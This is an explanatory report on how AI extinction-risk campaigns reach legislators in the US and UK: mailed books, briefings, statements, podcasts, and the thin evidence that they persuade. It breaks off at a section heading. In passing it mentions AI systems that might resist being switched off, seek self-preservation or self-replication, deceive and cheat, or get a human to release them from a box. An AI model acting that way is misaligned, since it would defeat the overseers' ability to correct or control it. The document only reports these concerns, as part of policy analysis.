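# How warnings of AI extinction risk reach policymakers: books, audio, briefings and the evidence on what persuades

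## Who warns legislators about AI extinction, and what stands in the way?

Since 2023 a few nonprofit groups, most of them American or British, have tried to persuade legislators that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone. They mail books to parliamentary offices, give podcast interviews, meet privately with politicians and their staff, encourage constituents to write in, and circulate statements for lawmakers to sign. The campaign is new and concerns technology that nobody has built yet, so many of the people it reaches have never had to form an opinion about it.

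Some experts warn that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at almost every mental task, could lead to the death of all humans. Campaigners call the chance of that outcome extinction risk. Leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence. Instead of writing such a system rule by rule, their engineers train a neural network, a vast set of adjustable numbers, on huge amounts of data. The network develops abilities that nobody specified and that nobody can reliably identify by inspecting the numbers. No one yet knows how to make sure that such a system, once it is far more capable than the people in charge of it, will pursue what they intended or let them switch it off.

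The starkest warning comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which holds that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (MIRI, 2025). Few of the scientists who share the worry are so certain, and some other scientists reject it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a superintelligent machine would have no built-in drive to preserve itself. The British government has taken a position between these views. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2025), then a junior technology minister, acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but said ministers had to take the possibility seriously.

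### The 2023 statement

Nearly every later pitch to a legislator relies on a 22-word sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It states that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The one-sentence statement got its force from the people who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. People who wrote the standard textbooks also signed, as did professors at Chinese universities, but nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The organisers confirmed each name by email or personal contact. Almost no working legislators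 signed, though the list includes Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, and Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who then sat in Britain's House of Lords.

The statement was deliberately short. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, another American nonprofit, had published a much longer open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. That letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, but signing it meant endorsing a specific demand. The shorter text makes no demand and was meant, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, to make severe concerns easier to voice and to let experts see how many of their colleagues shared them. To be broad enough for that, it leaves out any probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would happen. Altman could sign it and keep building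 AI, so his signature is evidence that he regarded the risk as serious in 2023, but not that he wanted anyone to stop.

Between late 2024 and May 2025, García Martínez met more than 70 British parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI, as she describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. An adviser who opens by asserting that AI could cause extinction invites the question "How so?" and lacks the standing to answer it herself. So García Martínez reads out the 2023 statement on extinction risk and hands over the list of signatories for the politician to read. Some remark on seeing Bill Gates's name. Her script credits the statement to Nobel Prize winners, among others, though Hinton and Hassabis won their prizes in 2024, after they had signed.

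When advocates cite the statement's prominent signatories, some parliamentarians suggest that technology executives talk up the power of their products to attract investment. García Martínez replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some company employees were willing to give up equity worth millions of dollars to speak out. This is a good answer about the scientists and employees, but it doesn't address the executives' motives. Critics suspected from the first week that the statement served the companies' publicity or their hopes of shaping regulation. Advocates also cite the signatories in support of conclusions that the statement does not contain. In a 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, the writer began with Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives and ended by urging governments to prevent superintelligence outright.

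### The groups that carry the warning

MIRI, founded in 2000, is the oldest of the groups sending these warnings. For about two decades it did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, then concluded that AI companies were heading for disaster and shifted to warning about the danger. Its best-known work is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares. About seven of its staff work on communications, and it expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. It wants an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence, and its researchers have drafted one.

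ControlAI works mainly through briefings, private meetings in which an adviser explains the issue to a legislator or a member of their staff and then asks for a specific action. In Britain, the adviser asks for a signature on a public statement. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 UK lawmakers had backed the campaign by July 2026. About three full-time advisers do the British parliamentary work, according to lgonza (2026) and a co-author, who declare a conflict of interest because their group collaborates with ControlAI.

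The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for a licensing system under which independent auditors would examine the most powerful AI models. It closed in 2025, after about two years, when its funding ran out. PauseAI, which the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, is closer to a protest movement. It seeks a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general systems. In written evidence to a bill committee, its British branch reported that it had helped organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025 and had coordinated a letter signed by over 60 British politicians (PauseAI UK, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, led by the physicist Max Tegmark, is much wealthier. It had an endowment of about $666 million in 2021, and it has offices in Washington, Brussels and London.

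These groups all warn of extinction from AI but propose different remedies, ranging from domestic regulation to a worldwide halt. A legislator can accept the warning without supporting a proposed remedy, so any count of supporters should include the wording of what they supported.

### The offices that receive it

García Martínez found that a British MP typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work, while members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures had two to four. Official figures for MPs are somewhat higher. In *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority*, an answer on behalf of the committee that oversees the funding of MPs' offices, Nichols (2026) said that the budget allows for a notional five full-time staff and that many MPs employ more. IPSA, the funding authority, mentioned offices with ten or more people, many of them part-time,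 in evidence to the House of Commons. Members of the House of Lords have less support, and some have no staff. The reason, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Peers* (2021), is that peers receive no money specifically for employing researchers and secretaries, though they may sponsor building passes for them.

More staff would not necessarily mean more reading about AI, because casework fills the day. Constituents bring problems with hospitals, school support, planning or potholes. For *Casework Crisis*, Lilly, a researcher at the Institute for Government in London, spoke to a Welsh MP, Ben Lake, who opened perhaps 40 new cases a month when he entered Parliament in 2017 and now opens 150. One staffer told her that an office that might once have received 1,000 emails a month can now receive double that. Nobody collects such figures centrally, so these are individual offices'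 own accounts, though IPSA's *Provisional staffing budgets for 2026-2027* records the same complaint from offices since the 2024 election. Letters about policy, including mass campaign emails, tend to make up most of the inbox, but offices generally answer people with urgent personal problems first. Electoral incentives also favour casework. The Labour MP Lizzi Collinge told Lilly that an hour in a church hall earns more praise than an hour of committee work.

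Unfamiliarity with AI is another obstacle. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she met knew AI only slightly, mostly from occasional use of a chatbot such as ChatGPT. One staffer told her it was good only for chicken recipes, and that even those were not very good. These politicians had agreed to a meeting about AI, so they were presumably more curious about it than average.

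American legislators have larger offices and more constituents. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted about 15 staffers per House member, about eight in Washington and the rest in the home district. The House has capped permanent staff at 18 per member since 1975. Kornberg and Whitehead (2026) point out in *Eight Solutions to Unstick Congress* that the country has gained more than 100 million people since then. Staffers screen meeting requests, read incoming material, write memos and often decide what the member sees. A group that says it has briefed a congressional office has often met a staffer rather than the member.

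Committees can also block a bill. A bill normally goes to the committee responsible for its subject, where members and specialist staff hold hearings and rewrite the text, and most bills get no further. By Petersen's count, House committee staff fell 38 percent, from 1,891 in 1977 to 1,170 in 2023. Kornberg and Whitehead note that neither chamber has a central technology committee, so many committees hold hearings on AI but none has produced effective regulation. They add that a small group of party leaders now writes many bills and pushes them to a vote, often bypassing committees. An advocate may therefore spend months persuading the right committee staffer and then find that party leaders are making the decision.

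Congress used to get technical advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and abolished in the 1990s. The office produced some 750 reports over 23 years. A team at the Government Accountability Office, the congressional audit body, has taken over part of the work since 2019, but much of the gap remains. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says staffers come to him with no instruction except that the boss wants to "do something on AI". Briefings sponsored by AI companies help fill the gap. Warnings about extinction therefore compete with casework, every other policy issue and a better-funded account of the same technology.

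It is hard to measure how little time is left for AI. The director of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbyist, guessed that an average congressional staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about it, but that was before the rush of AI bills in 2026. Surveys of senior staff give some support to the view that Congress is short of time and resources. In an older survey that Brookings discussed, only 6 percent were very satisfied that members had adequate time and resources to consider policy. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) reports an improvement between 2022 and 2023, most visibly in access to nonpartisan expertise, though staffers still thought that Congress needed more.

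### From delivery to law

Under these conditions a campaign can look like a triumph or a waste of postage, depending on where one measures it. Six steps separate a parcel from a statute:

1. Material delivered: the book, letter or briefing paper arrives at the office.
2. Material read: the legislator, or a staffer who reports to the legislator, goes through it.
3. Argument understood: that person could explain to a colleague why superintelligence might be dangerous.
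4. Public stance taken: the legislator signs, speaks, or asks a question on the record.
5. Bill introduced: a member puts a draft law before the legislature.
6. Law passed.

Campaigners can count their own deliveries, but they can't see whether legislators read or understand the material. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians will not tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, so she disregards compliments and looks for actions, such as a signature, an introduction to a colleague or an offer to sponsor an event. A public stance is the earliest step that an outsider can easily check.

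Success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next because each depends on something different. Delivery takes money, reading takes a staffer's spare time, and a signature depends partly on how politically safe it looks. The number of legislators needed also differs. Offices read individually, and one willing member can introduce a bill, but a law needs a majority. Legislators can also skip steps. Some politicians signed ControlAI's statement without a meeting, according to lgonza, and a signature doesn't show how much the signer had read. MIRI reports that several members of Congress told its staff the book had influenced their thinking, but says it "remains to be seen how much this translates into action".

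A British parliamentarian could sign ControlAI's statement in good conscience while doubting that extinction is likely. The statement mentions extinction only in its opening line, which attributes the warning to Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives in wording close to that of the 2023 statement. The signatories themselves affirm that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems.

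Sobel, a Labour MP, wrote in 2026 that he had joined the more than 125 parliamentarians behind ControlAI's call. On 8 September he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted and which would make developing superintelligence in the UK a crime. It is a private member's bill, brought by an individual member rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) says members often propose them to draw attention to an issue. On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but were considering narrower measures on national security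 risks.

Legislators' stated support has sometimes led to a law. In the comparison by lgonza and the co-author, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion for the climate campaign that Friends of the Earth launched in 2005, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. About 200,000 people wrote letters for that campaign, and most politicians already accepted its cause. Zero Hour is a smaller climate group. Since 2020, 246 parliamentarians have backed its bill, about twice ControlAI's total, but lgonza and the co-author credit it with no law.

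## How does a book get to a legislator, and is it read?

The Yudkowsky–Soares book went on sale in the United States on 16 September 2025, but some people in Congress and the executive branch had seen it by June. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, had been giving out advance copies himself. He had few to spare, so he asked supporters to connect him with any policymaker or policy analyst who should see one early.

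*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) is 272 pages long, or about nine hours of reading at two minutes a page. A lobbyist roughly guessed that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If that is right, reading the book would use up about two decades of that time. People also read in the evenings or listen to the audiobook, but much of the launch still had to influence officials who would never open the book or who needed a reason to open it.

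### Advance copies and endorsements

A book from an acquaintance gets past the staffer who opens the legislator's post, and the giver will want to know what the legislator thought of it. One supporter suggested that important people would be more curious about a book that was not yet on sale.

The endorsement from Ben Bernanke, the Nobel-winning economist and former chairman of the Federal Reserve, shows how much this stage relied on personal connections. Someone helping to find endorsements had grown up around Washington with the son of a prominent economist, and the two still played board games online every week. The friend got an advance copy, liked it and recommended it to Bernanke, who called the book "clearly written and compelling". The next step was to ask Bernanke to pass it to Barack Obama, but that seems to have come to nothing.

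An endorsement helps a busy official decide whether a book is safe to take seriously. A title announcing that everyone will die makes many people suspect a crank, and the names on the cover are the quickest check. MIRI therefore wanted people whose careers a congressional office would respect. By June it had four former national security officials:

- Jon Wolfsthal, Obama's senior adviser on nuclear weapons
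- Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's Joint AI Center
- Suzanne Spaulding, who had led the government's work on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection
- R.P. Eddy, a director on Bill Clinton's National Security Council

Fiona Hill, another former National Security Council official, was among the further endorsers that MIRI listed on publication day in *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!*

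These people did not all endorse the same thing. Wolfsthal found a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". Shanahan was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction, but he conceded that this might be a failure of imagination and recommended the book's proposals for global guardrails. Spaulding said readers could find the book fascinating without agreeing with its predictions or remedies. Bernanke recommended it as an account of the risks without saying how large he thought they were. A staffer who took the cover to mean that all of them agreed with the title would be misreading it, much as one might misread Altman's signature on the 2023 statement.

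When Bourgon announced the first endorsements on a forum, a reader objected that endorsements are filtered evidence, because a publisher can send a book to a great many people and print only the kind replies. A job applicant's references are filtered too, but the applicant has only a few former managers to choose from, and they have seen the applicant work. A publisher can choose from almost anyone, including a famous economist with no special knowledge of whether superintelligence would kill people.

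MIRI replied that, apart from a few known allies, it had mostly picked people whose endorsement would help, without knowing whether they would like the book. Its staff would have bet beforehand that Bernanke, Shanahan, Spaulding, the geneticist George Church and the security expert Bruce Schneier would each disagree with the book or never read it. Schneier's regular readers were also surprised, because they knew him as a sceptic about extinction. MIRI added that it had not approached very many people and had received hardly any negative reactions, though some people never answered and might have disliked what they read.

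This addresses the suspicion that MIRI approached only its friends. But the reply included no figures for how many people MIRI approached, so the published endorsements could still be a small, favourable selection of the responses. Four endorsements from former security officials would be impressive if MIRI had written to ten such people, but unremarkable if it had written to two hundred.

Others granted that a blurb is weak evidence that a book is correct, but defended the endorsements as evidence of what respectable people will now say in public. People worried about AI had sought such endorsements for years and failed to get them. The person who had supplied the Bernanke connection was less sure, and guessed that the book would have collected roughly the same blurbs in 2021, perhaps even in 2016, because general readers find it persuasive. Without an earlier book of similar quality and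 an equally blunt title, it is hard to tell whether respectable people have become more willing to endorse the warning or this book is more persuasive.

All five security officials had left the posts that made their names useful. Bourgon reported that many of the serving legislators, officials and staff he had spoken to declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private. García Martínez disregards compliments from parliamentarians, with good reason. Some of this praise may have been politeness, but some was probably sincere, from people who saw no advantage in being quoted. Bourgon concluded that a critical mass of policymakers willing to discuss the subject openly was still a long way off.

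Several people who work on AI safety doubted that the book would convince anyone who already had detailed objections to its argument, but expected it to do better with readers who had never thought the matter through. If García Martínez's estimate of how little British parliamentarians know about AI is right, most legislators are in the second group. The book leaves some expert objections unanswered, but that matters less for these readers, at least until a lobbyist or a better-informed colleague raises one.

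### The bestseller list

An official who sees a book on the *New York Times* bestseller list can infer that other people have heard of it, including journalists and perhaps constituents. A book needs many sales in a single week to make the list. MIRI explained to its supporters that preorders count together with first-week sales, so orders placed over four months all help. Supporters also passed on advice that American orders count most, and that an order of about ten copies is fine but one of more than about 50 can attract a penalty.

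MIRI therefore asked many people to buy a few copies each. Before publication, Yudkowsky and Soares offered buyers an online conversation between Soares and the blogger Tim Urban in August and an online question session with both authors on 4 September. Bourgon asked people not to buy books just to inflate the figures, saying those copies would be thrown away or used as monitor stands.

The book reached number 8 and number 7 on the list shortly after publication. MIRI later told its supporters that the book might never have appeared there without their help. The ranking therefore partly reflects how well a committed community can coordinate its purchases, and the sales don't show that an equal number of people outside that community had become worried about AI. An official who sees "bestseller" on the cover can't tell how many of the buyers were already supporters.

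MIRI (2025) disclosed in its year-end fundraising appeal that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had brought in. It accepts the loss as a cost of warning people. A group without MIRI's reserves could not easily copy the method.

Ten days after publication, Soares appeared in conversation with Wolfsthal at a branch of Politics and Prose, a Washington bookshop. The event was free and required no booking. For a congressional staffer, an event like this has advantages over a meeting. The staffer can listen for an hour, ask a question and leave without committing the office to anything, and can see a former White House official take the author seriously. However, MIRI wrote on publication day that it wanted everyone to be talking about the danger, "not just policymakers and technical folks".

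### A copy for every office

A simpler method is to send the book to every member of Congress. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had someone deliver its new book to all 535 members. A supporter suggested that MIRI consider something similar, because people in Washington spend less time online than people in technology do. At the list price of $30, a copy of the Yudkowsky–Soares book for each member would cost about $16,000. That is far less than the cost of a national publicity campaign, which helps explain why mass delivery is so common.

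Someone familiar with Washington warned that many books sent to legislators end up in charity shops and little free libraries. This person had one at home, by a senior figure at Microsoft, that still contained a letter in which the sender hoped the congressman would enjoy it. This is only an anecdote, and it comes from a biased sample, because a book that a staffer kept would never turn up in a charity shop. Some of the discarded copies may also have been read first. The same person conceded that sending books might have some merit, since the practice has survived so long.

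The largest recent book delivery on a comparable subject concerned nuclear weapons. On 11 March 2025, nearly 30 people from more than ten organisations took signed copies of Annie Jacobsen's *Nuclear War: A Scenario* to every member of Congress. Ploughshares, an American foundation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, organised the delivery. Its account, *The Nuclear Threat Reduction Community Delivers* (2025), describes the books as one part of a larger effort. A sympathetic congressman opened the day, the visitors left educational material and offered advice, and the partner groups encouraged their followers to urge their representatives to read the book.

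Ploughshares reported that offices in both parties were "eager to receive" the material, but an office can easily be polite about a gift. The organisers were writing just over two weeks later, too early to know much more, and they reported no vote, bill or speech that followed. One participant reasonably called the day an initial step. The other activities probably matter more than delivering the book, because they give a staffer some reason to read it. For instance, a constituent might ask about it, or a visitor might call back.

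PauseAI US's *Gov't Action Kit* (September 2024) is a plan to send kits to about 600 people: every representative, senator and governor, the president, the vice president and the cabinet. Another 200 would go to news organisations. Each kit would hold two paperbacks by the project's leader, Louis Berman, a hand-signed letter, a booklet of legislative ideas, a postcard of facts, a T-shirt, a baseball cap and stickers. The budget was $50,000, or a little over $60 a kit, and Berman had pledged $10,000 of it.

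A volunteer living in the recipient's constituency would post each kit. Team members would then phone every office and try to convince the staff that their boss should look at it. PauseAI US described this as a classic sales exercise. Its stretch goal was to meet a tenth of the 600 recipients or their staff, which would mean 60 meetings. The planners called the kits a conversation starter and wrote that nobody should expect them to lead directly to legislation.

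The planners openly acknowledged that recipients might be indifferent, that industry representatives might be more persuasive, and that the message might even backfire. PauseAI volunteers had already met dozens of politicians in the United States and abroad, with mixed results and no resulting law, because their message was, in the planners' words, "a tough, tough sell". The plan shows what experienced volunteers expected a parcel to achieve, but it is not evidence that 600 officials received one.

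### Brad Sherman and the book

The clearest public use of the Yudkowsky–Soares book by a legislator came in January 2026, when Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held up a copy at a congressional hearing and recommended it. He complained that AI companies were not really focused on the issue it raised, and said the title told you everything. A supporter of the book called this a clear success for the idea behind it, because someone in power now had an object to hold up and point to.

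In late February Congressman Sherman's office then announced a bill, the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. It would authorise federal research grants and set up a programme at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication and goals of their own, and ways to prevent these from arising. Sherman's office wrote that the book's title summarises the risk, and that it had consulted Soares in developing the bill.

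Few books have as much to show within six months. But the book may not have persuaded Sherman, who had been saying something similar since 2007. In a speech that year he described engineered intelligence as an issue "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons". By engineered intelligence he meant minds more capable than ours that computer engineers or bioengineers might create. Experts had told the House Science Committee to expect a computer that exceeded human intelligence in roughly 25 years. Sherman expected such machines to help build better ones, in what he called a positive feedback loop. He also argued that a malevolent computer would be dangerous even if it stayed in its box, because some human being would help it in return for a good stock tip.

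So the book didn't give Sherman the belief, and some of what he says suggests that it didn't change it much either. His announcement dwells on machines becoming self-aware, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on self-awareness. They want an international halt, whereas Sherman's office asked for a few million dollars for research, noting that the six-month pause proposed in 2023 never happened, "nor is any future pause likely". MIRI welcomed the bill as a sign that policymakers were beginning to recognise catastrophic risks, but repeated that it thought international coordination was necessary.

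That June, Sherman (2026) made a smaller proposal in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which would have added one sentence to a larger bill. The sentence would have recorded the "sense of Congress", a formal opinion with no legal force, that the government should work with leading AI companies on research to control these same tendencies. It listed them, from self-awareness to self-replication, in nearly the same words as the February announcement, but included no programme or grant and did not mention the book. It proposed the companies as partners, although his office had complained in February that they were doing very little about catastrophic risks.

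The book probably made it easier for Sherman to raise the subject. A congressman who talks about malevolent computers can sound eccentric, but Sherman could point to a bestseller whose endorsers include a general and a Federal Reserve chairman to show that other people share the concern. The book also gave his staff an author to consult. It may have affected the timing too, but so may other sources. The February announcement also cites research in *Nature* on AI models that deceive and cheat, and predictions by Sam Altman and others that AI will surpass human intelligence within a few years, so Sherman could have written much of it without Yudkowsky and Soares.

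Some people who had worried about AI for years learned only from the hearing that Sherman had been worried for nearly two decades, and one called it a major failure not to have found him earlier. Others pointed out that several groups had been in contact with his office in recent years. A book that legislators can hold up in public may sometimes be more useful for identifying those who are already concerned than for persuading others.

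It would be better evidence if a member of Congress with no record on the subject read the book and then did something new. MIRI reported that the book influenced the thinking of various members, and some of them may fit that description. But it gave no names or number, and the claim appeared in an appeal for $6 million. MIRI also wrote that its conversations with policymakers felt "meaningfully more productive" than a year earlier, but a year of rapid progress in AI would have made them somewhat more productive even without the book.

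The book may have influenced Senator Bernie Sanders. Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers briefed him on superintelligence in early 2026, and he released a video of the meeting. In September he announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His proposal is much closer than Sherman's to what Yudkowsky and Soares want. But any influence they had on him may have come from the meeting, with the book serving at most as an introduction.

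### Books in the House of Lords

British peers held two debates on advanced AI in January 2026, four months after the Yudkowsky–Soares book came out. The first was about systems that might escape human control, and the second was about an international moratorium on superintelligence. Both topics closely matched the book's subject, but none of the more than twenty speakers across the two days named it.

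They cited many other sources. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records that peers in the first debate quoted the 2023 statement, the head of MI5 and several AI executives, and that one recommended the film *Ex Machina*. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) shows that Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened the second debate with a warning that Amodei of Anthropic had issued that week. Hunt and several others thanked ControlAI for its support. Peers with few or no staff are likely to rely on whoever helps them prepare, and a short, new quotation from the head of an AI company is easier to use in a four-minute speech than a 272-page book.

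Some of the book's language may have reached legislators without the book being named. Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted", and MIRI has cited the spread of that idea as a sign of progress. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee told the first debate that AI systems are grown rather than built piece by piece like a machine, so that even their developers don't understand them. Lord Clement-Jones made the same point three weeks later. They could have picked up the idea from the book, from an adviser who had read it, or from a newspaper, which makes the book's effect hard to measure.

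Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who had called the first debate, told the committee that his lifelong interest in the subject began when he read *The Silicon Idol*, by an Oxford astrophysicist. He said he had spoken about his concerns in the Lords while still in his twenties, and in 2026 he was raising them again. A count of reactions in the book's first six months would have shown little of this influence. People's memories of what first influenced them are unreliable, and for every reader like Fairfax, hundreds may have forgotten the book within a week. Even so, six months is a short time to judge the Yudkowsky–Soares book's effect.

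### Two texts that reached national leaders

Campaigners sometimes cite two other works as proof that writing about extinction can reach the top of a government. One is *The Precipice*, a 2020 book about threats to humanity's survival by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, quoted Ord at the United Nations in September 2021. Johnson told the delegates that a typical mammalian species lasts about a million years and that humanity has existed for about 200,000 (*PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, 2021). If that million years were a human lifetime, he said, we would be sixteen and, in Ord's words, "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble".

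Johnson named Ord but not the book, and used the line to argue for cutting carbon emissions before the climate summit in Glasgow. Ord ranks AI well above climate change as a threat to humanity's survival, but Johnson mentioned AI once, as a technology that could help to produce food. The speech shows that Ord's line reached the prime minister, or at least whoever helped to write the speech, but not that Ord's argument about AI did.

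The other work is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes a race between American and Chinese AI projects that ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the columnist Ross Douthat in a May 2025 *New York Times* interview that he had read the paper by one of Douthat's earlier guests, who was Kokotajlo. In *AI #117*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cited Vance as an example of why people should write essays, since someone important might read them, and judged that Vance was really thinking about the subject. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later work by the same team, also count Vance among the scenario's millions of readers.

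Praise alone is weaker evidence that a politician has read something, since few politicians volunteer that they haven't finished it. Vance did so in 2026, when he was asked about the Pope's encyclical on AI and replied that it "sounds very profound" and that he had not yet fully read it (Scanlon, *Vance says Pope Leo’s new encyclical ‘sounds very profound’*).

People who wanted *AI 2027* to succeed disagreed about what it had achieved with Vance, who had raised the possibility of pausing AI development but worried that China would gain if America paused alone. One critic concluded that the scenario had failed completely, because its most important reader still saw a pause mainly as a way to lose a race. Another thought this far too harsh, because American officials had treated every new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, and the vice president had still mentioned a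 pause out of concern that AI might escape human control.

The second reading seems a fairer judgement of a single piece of writing, but the critic identified the real difficulty. Vance could accept the danger in the scenario and still reject the remedy, because the scenario did not show him how to stop without losing. Kokotajlo's team has since tried to fill that gap with *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), in which the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work on making it safe.

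## Do podcasts, audiobooks and films reach officials?

A staffer with no time to read a book may still listen to one on the way to work, so campaigners have put their warnings about extinction into audiobooks, podcasts, online videos and a cinema documentary. These may reach a legislator directly or through a staffer who passes on what they heard. They can also influence an office where nobody has heard or seen them, if enough voters or a well-known host start talking about the subject.

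Campaigners usually know the size of their audience from platform or box-office figures, but they rarely know how many officials are in it. A video with two million views may not have reached any legislators, while a podcast with 300 listeners could matter a good deal if ten of them write memos for senators.

### What officials say they listen to

The most detailed freely available figures on Congress date from 2017. National Journal's *Washington in the Information Age* surveyed almost 1,200 policy professionals online, including 154 who worked on Capitol Hill. Of those 154, 43 percent listened to a podcast at least once during the workday, up from 33 percent a year earlier, and about 55 percent read something in print. Only 13 percent of respondents in federal agencies listened to podcasts.

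Officials may listen to podcasts without relying on them to make decisions. National Journal also asked what people used to form an opinion before a critical vote. Among the Capitol Hill respondents, 73 percent chose research reports and 71 percent chose the Congressional Research Service, which writes nonpartisan analysis for members. Events and briefings got 44 percent and lobbyists 35 percent. Podcasts were not an option, so the survey doesn't show where they would have ranked.

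Many respondents thought online video was more emotional, more prone to bias and slower to take in than text. One congressional staffer objected that video needs sound, so it can't be watched in meetings and is inconsiderate in a shared office.

Some of this has probably changed. The average congressional staffer is 27, according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, and so was a teenager in 2017. But National Journal charges $3,750 for the 2022 edition of its survey, and the newer free polls are much less detailed. In one that HillFaith describes, apparently from 2025, 46 percent of the congressional staff polled named news sites as their primary source of news, 32 percent named social media, 17 percent "independent media" and 5 percent cable television. Podcasts presumably fall under independent media, but the poll had no separate category for them or for print.

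In 2026 two consulting firms surveyed 400 Washington insiders. The Center Square reported that 36 percent called podcasts their main source of information while commuting, and that half thought podcasts were at least as influential as traditional media. The firms drew their sample from a list that mixes policymakers with advocates and political professionals. None of these surveys gives separate figures for legislators, and none covers Britain or Canada.

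### The audiobook and the interviews

Audible, Amazon's audiobook service, named the Yudkowsky–Soares book one of the best of 2025, according to MIRI. Busy people can listen to an audiobook while doing something else, but it still takes hours to finish. The Audible listing reflects a judgement of quality rather than audience size, and there is no public count of how many people listened or how many of them worked in government.

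An interview takes much less effort to follow. The authors discussed the book on the BBC and ABC, and appeared on *War Room*, the daily programme of Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. In 2026 Soares gave long interviews to two British outlets, the left-wing Novara Media and the conservative podcast *Americano*, and Bourgon appeared on Fox News.

This range makes sense because Washington's audiences have split. A survey of policy insiders by the communications firm Avoq (2026) found that, among opinion leaders, Democrats most often followed Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*. Republicans most often followed the congressional reporter Jake Sherman, and those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement followed Elon Musk. Klein interviewed Yudkowsky on his podcast in October 2025. That interview may have reached more Democratic staffers than dozens of smaller shows, though people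 who follow Klein don't necessarily hear every episode.

A host can also become an ally. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that Bannon endorsed a declaration of AI policy priorities, including "Keeping Humans In Charge". By September 2026, Bannon and Sanders had appeared at the same AI safety rally, CBS News reported. But Bannon was hostile to the big technology companies long before the book came out, so the interviews may have just given him new arguments for opposing them.

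JD Vance, the most senior official known to have engaged with this material, mentioned in an interview that he had read *AI 2027* but had not listened to Douthat's podcast with Kokotajlo. One case is weak evidence about officials in general, but they rarely say which version reached them.

### Podcasts made for Washington

The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that closed in 2025, released ten episodes of a podcast about what AI means for American policy between June 2024 and June 2025. Gabe Alfour of the AI company Conjecture talked about superintelligence, loss of control and international treaties, but most guests discussed other subjects, such as watermarking, Chinese surveillance, forecasting or the future of office work. A staffer could have subscribed for the ordinary policy discussion and also heard about superintelligence and loss of control.

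MIRI has since adopted a similar plan. In 2026 it launched AI StopWatch, which publishes news and commentary daily and has a podcast version. It covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, because MIRI hopes that people who come for the other topics will be more willing to consider its view of the long-term danger. Neither group has said how many of its listeners are officials.

Recordings of staff briefings seem more likely to reach officials. The Congressional Internet Caucus Academy holds lunchtime panels for congressional staff and publishes the audio, so staffers who miss a panel can listen later. Its session of 12 June 2026, *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order*, had speakers from Google, Comcast, a law firm and two think tanks, but none from a group that campaigns about extinction. Given how many staffers said in 2017 that they used briefings to form opinions, speaking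 on such a panel might help a campaigner more than hosting a podcast. This is a guess, because the Academy's recording has no audience figure either.

### Buying a bigger audience

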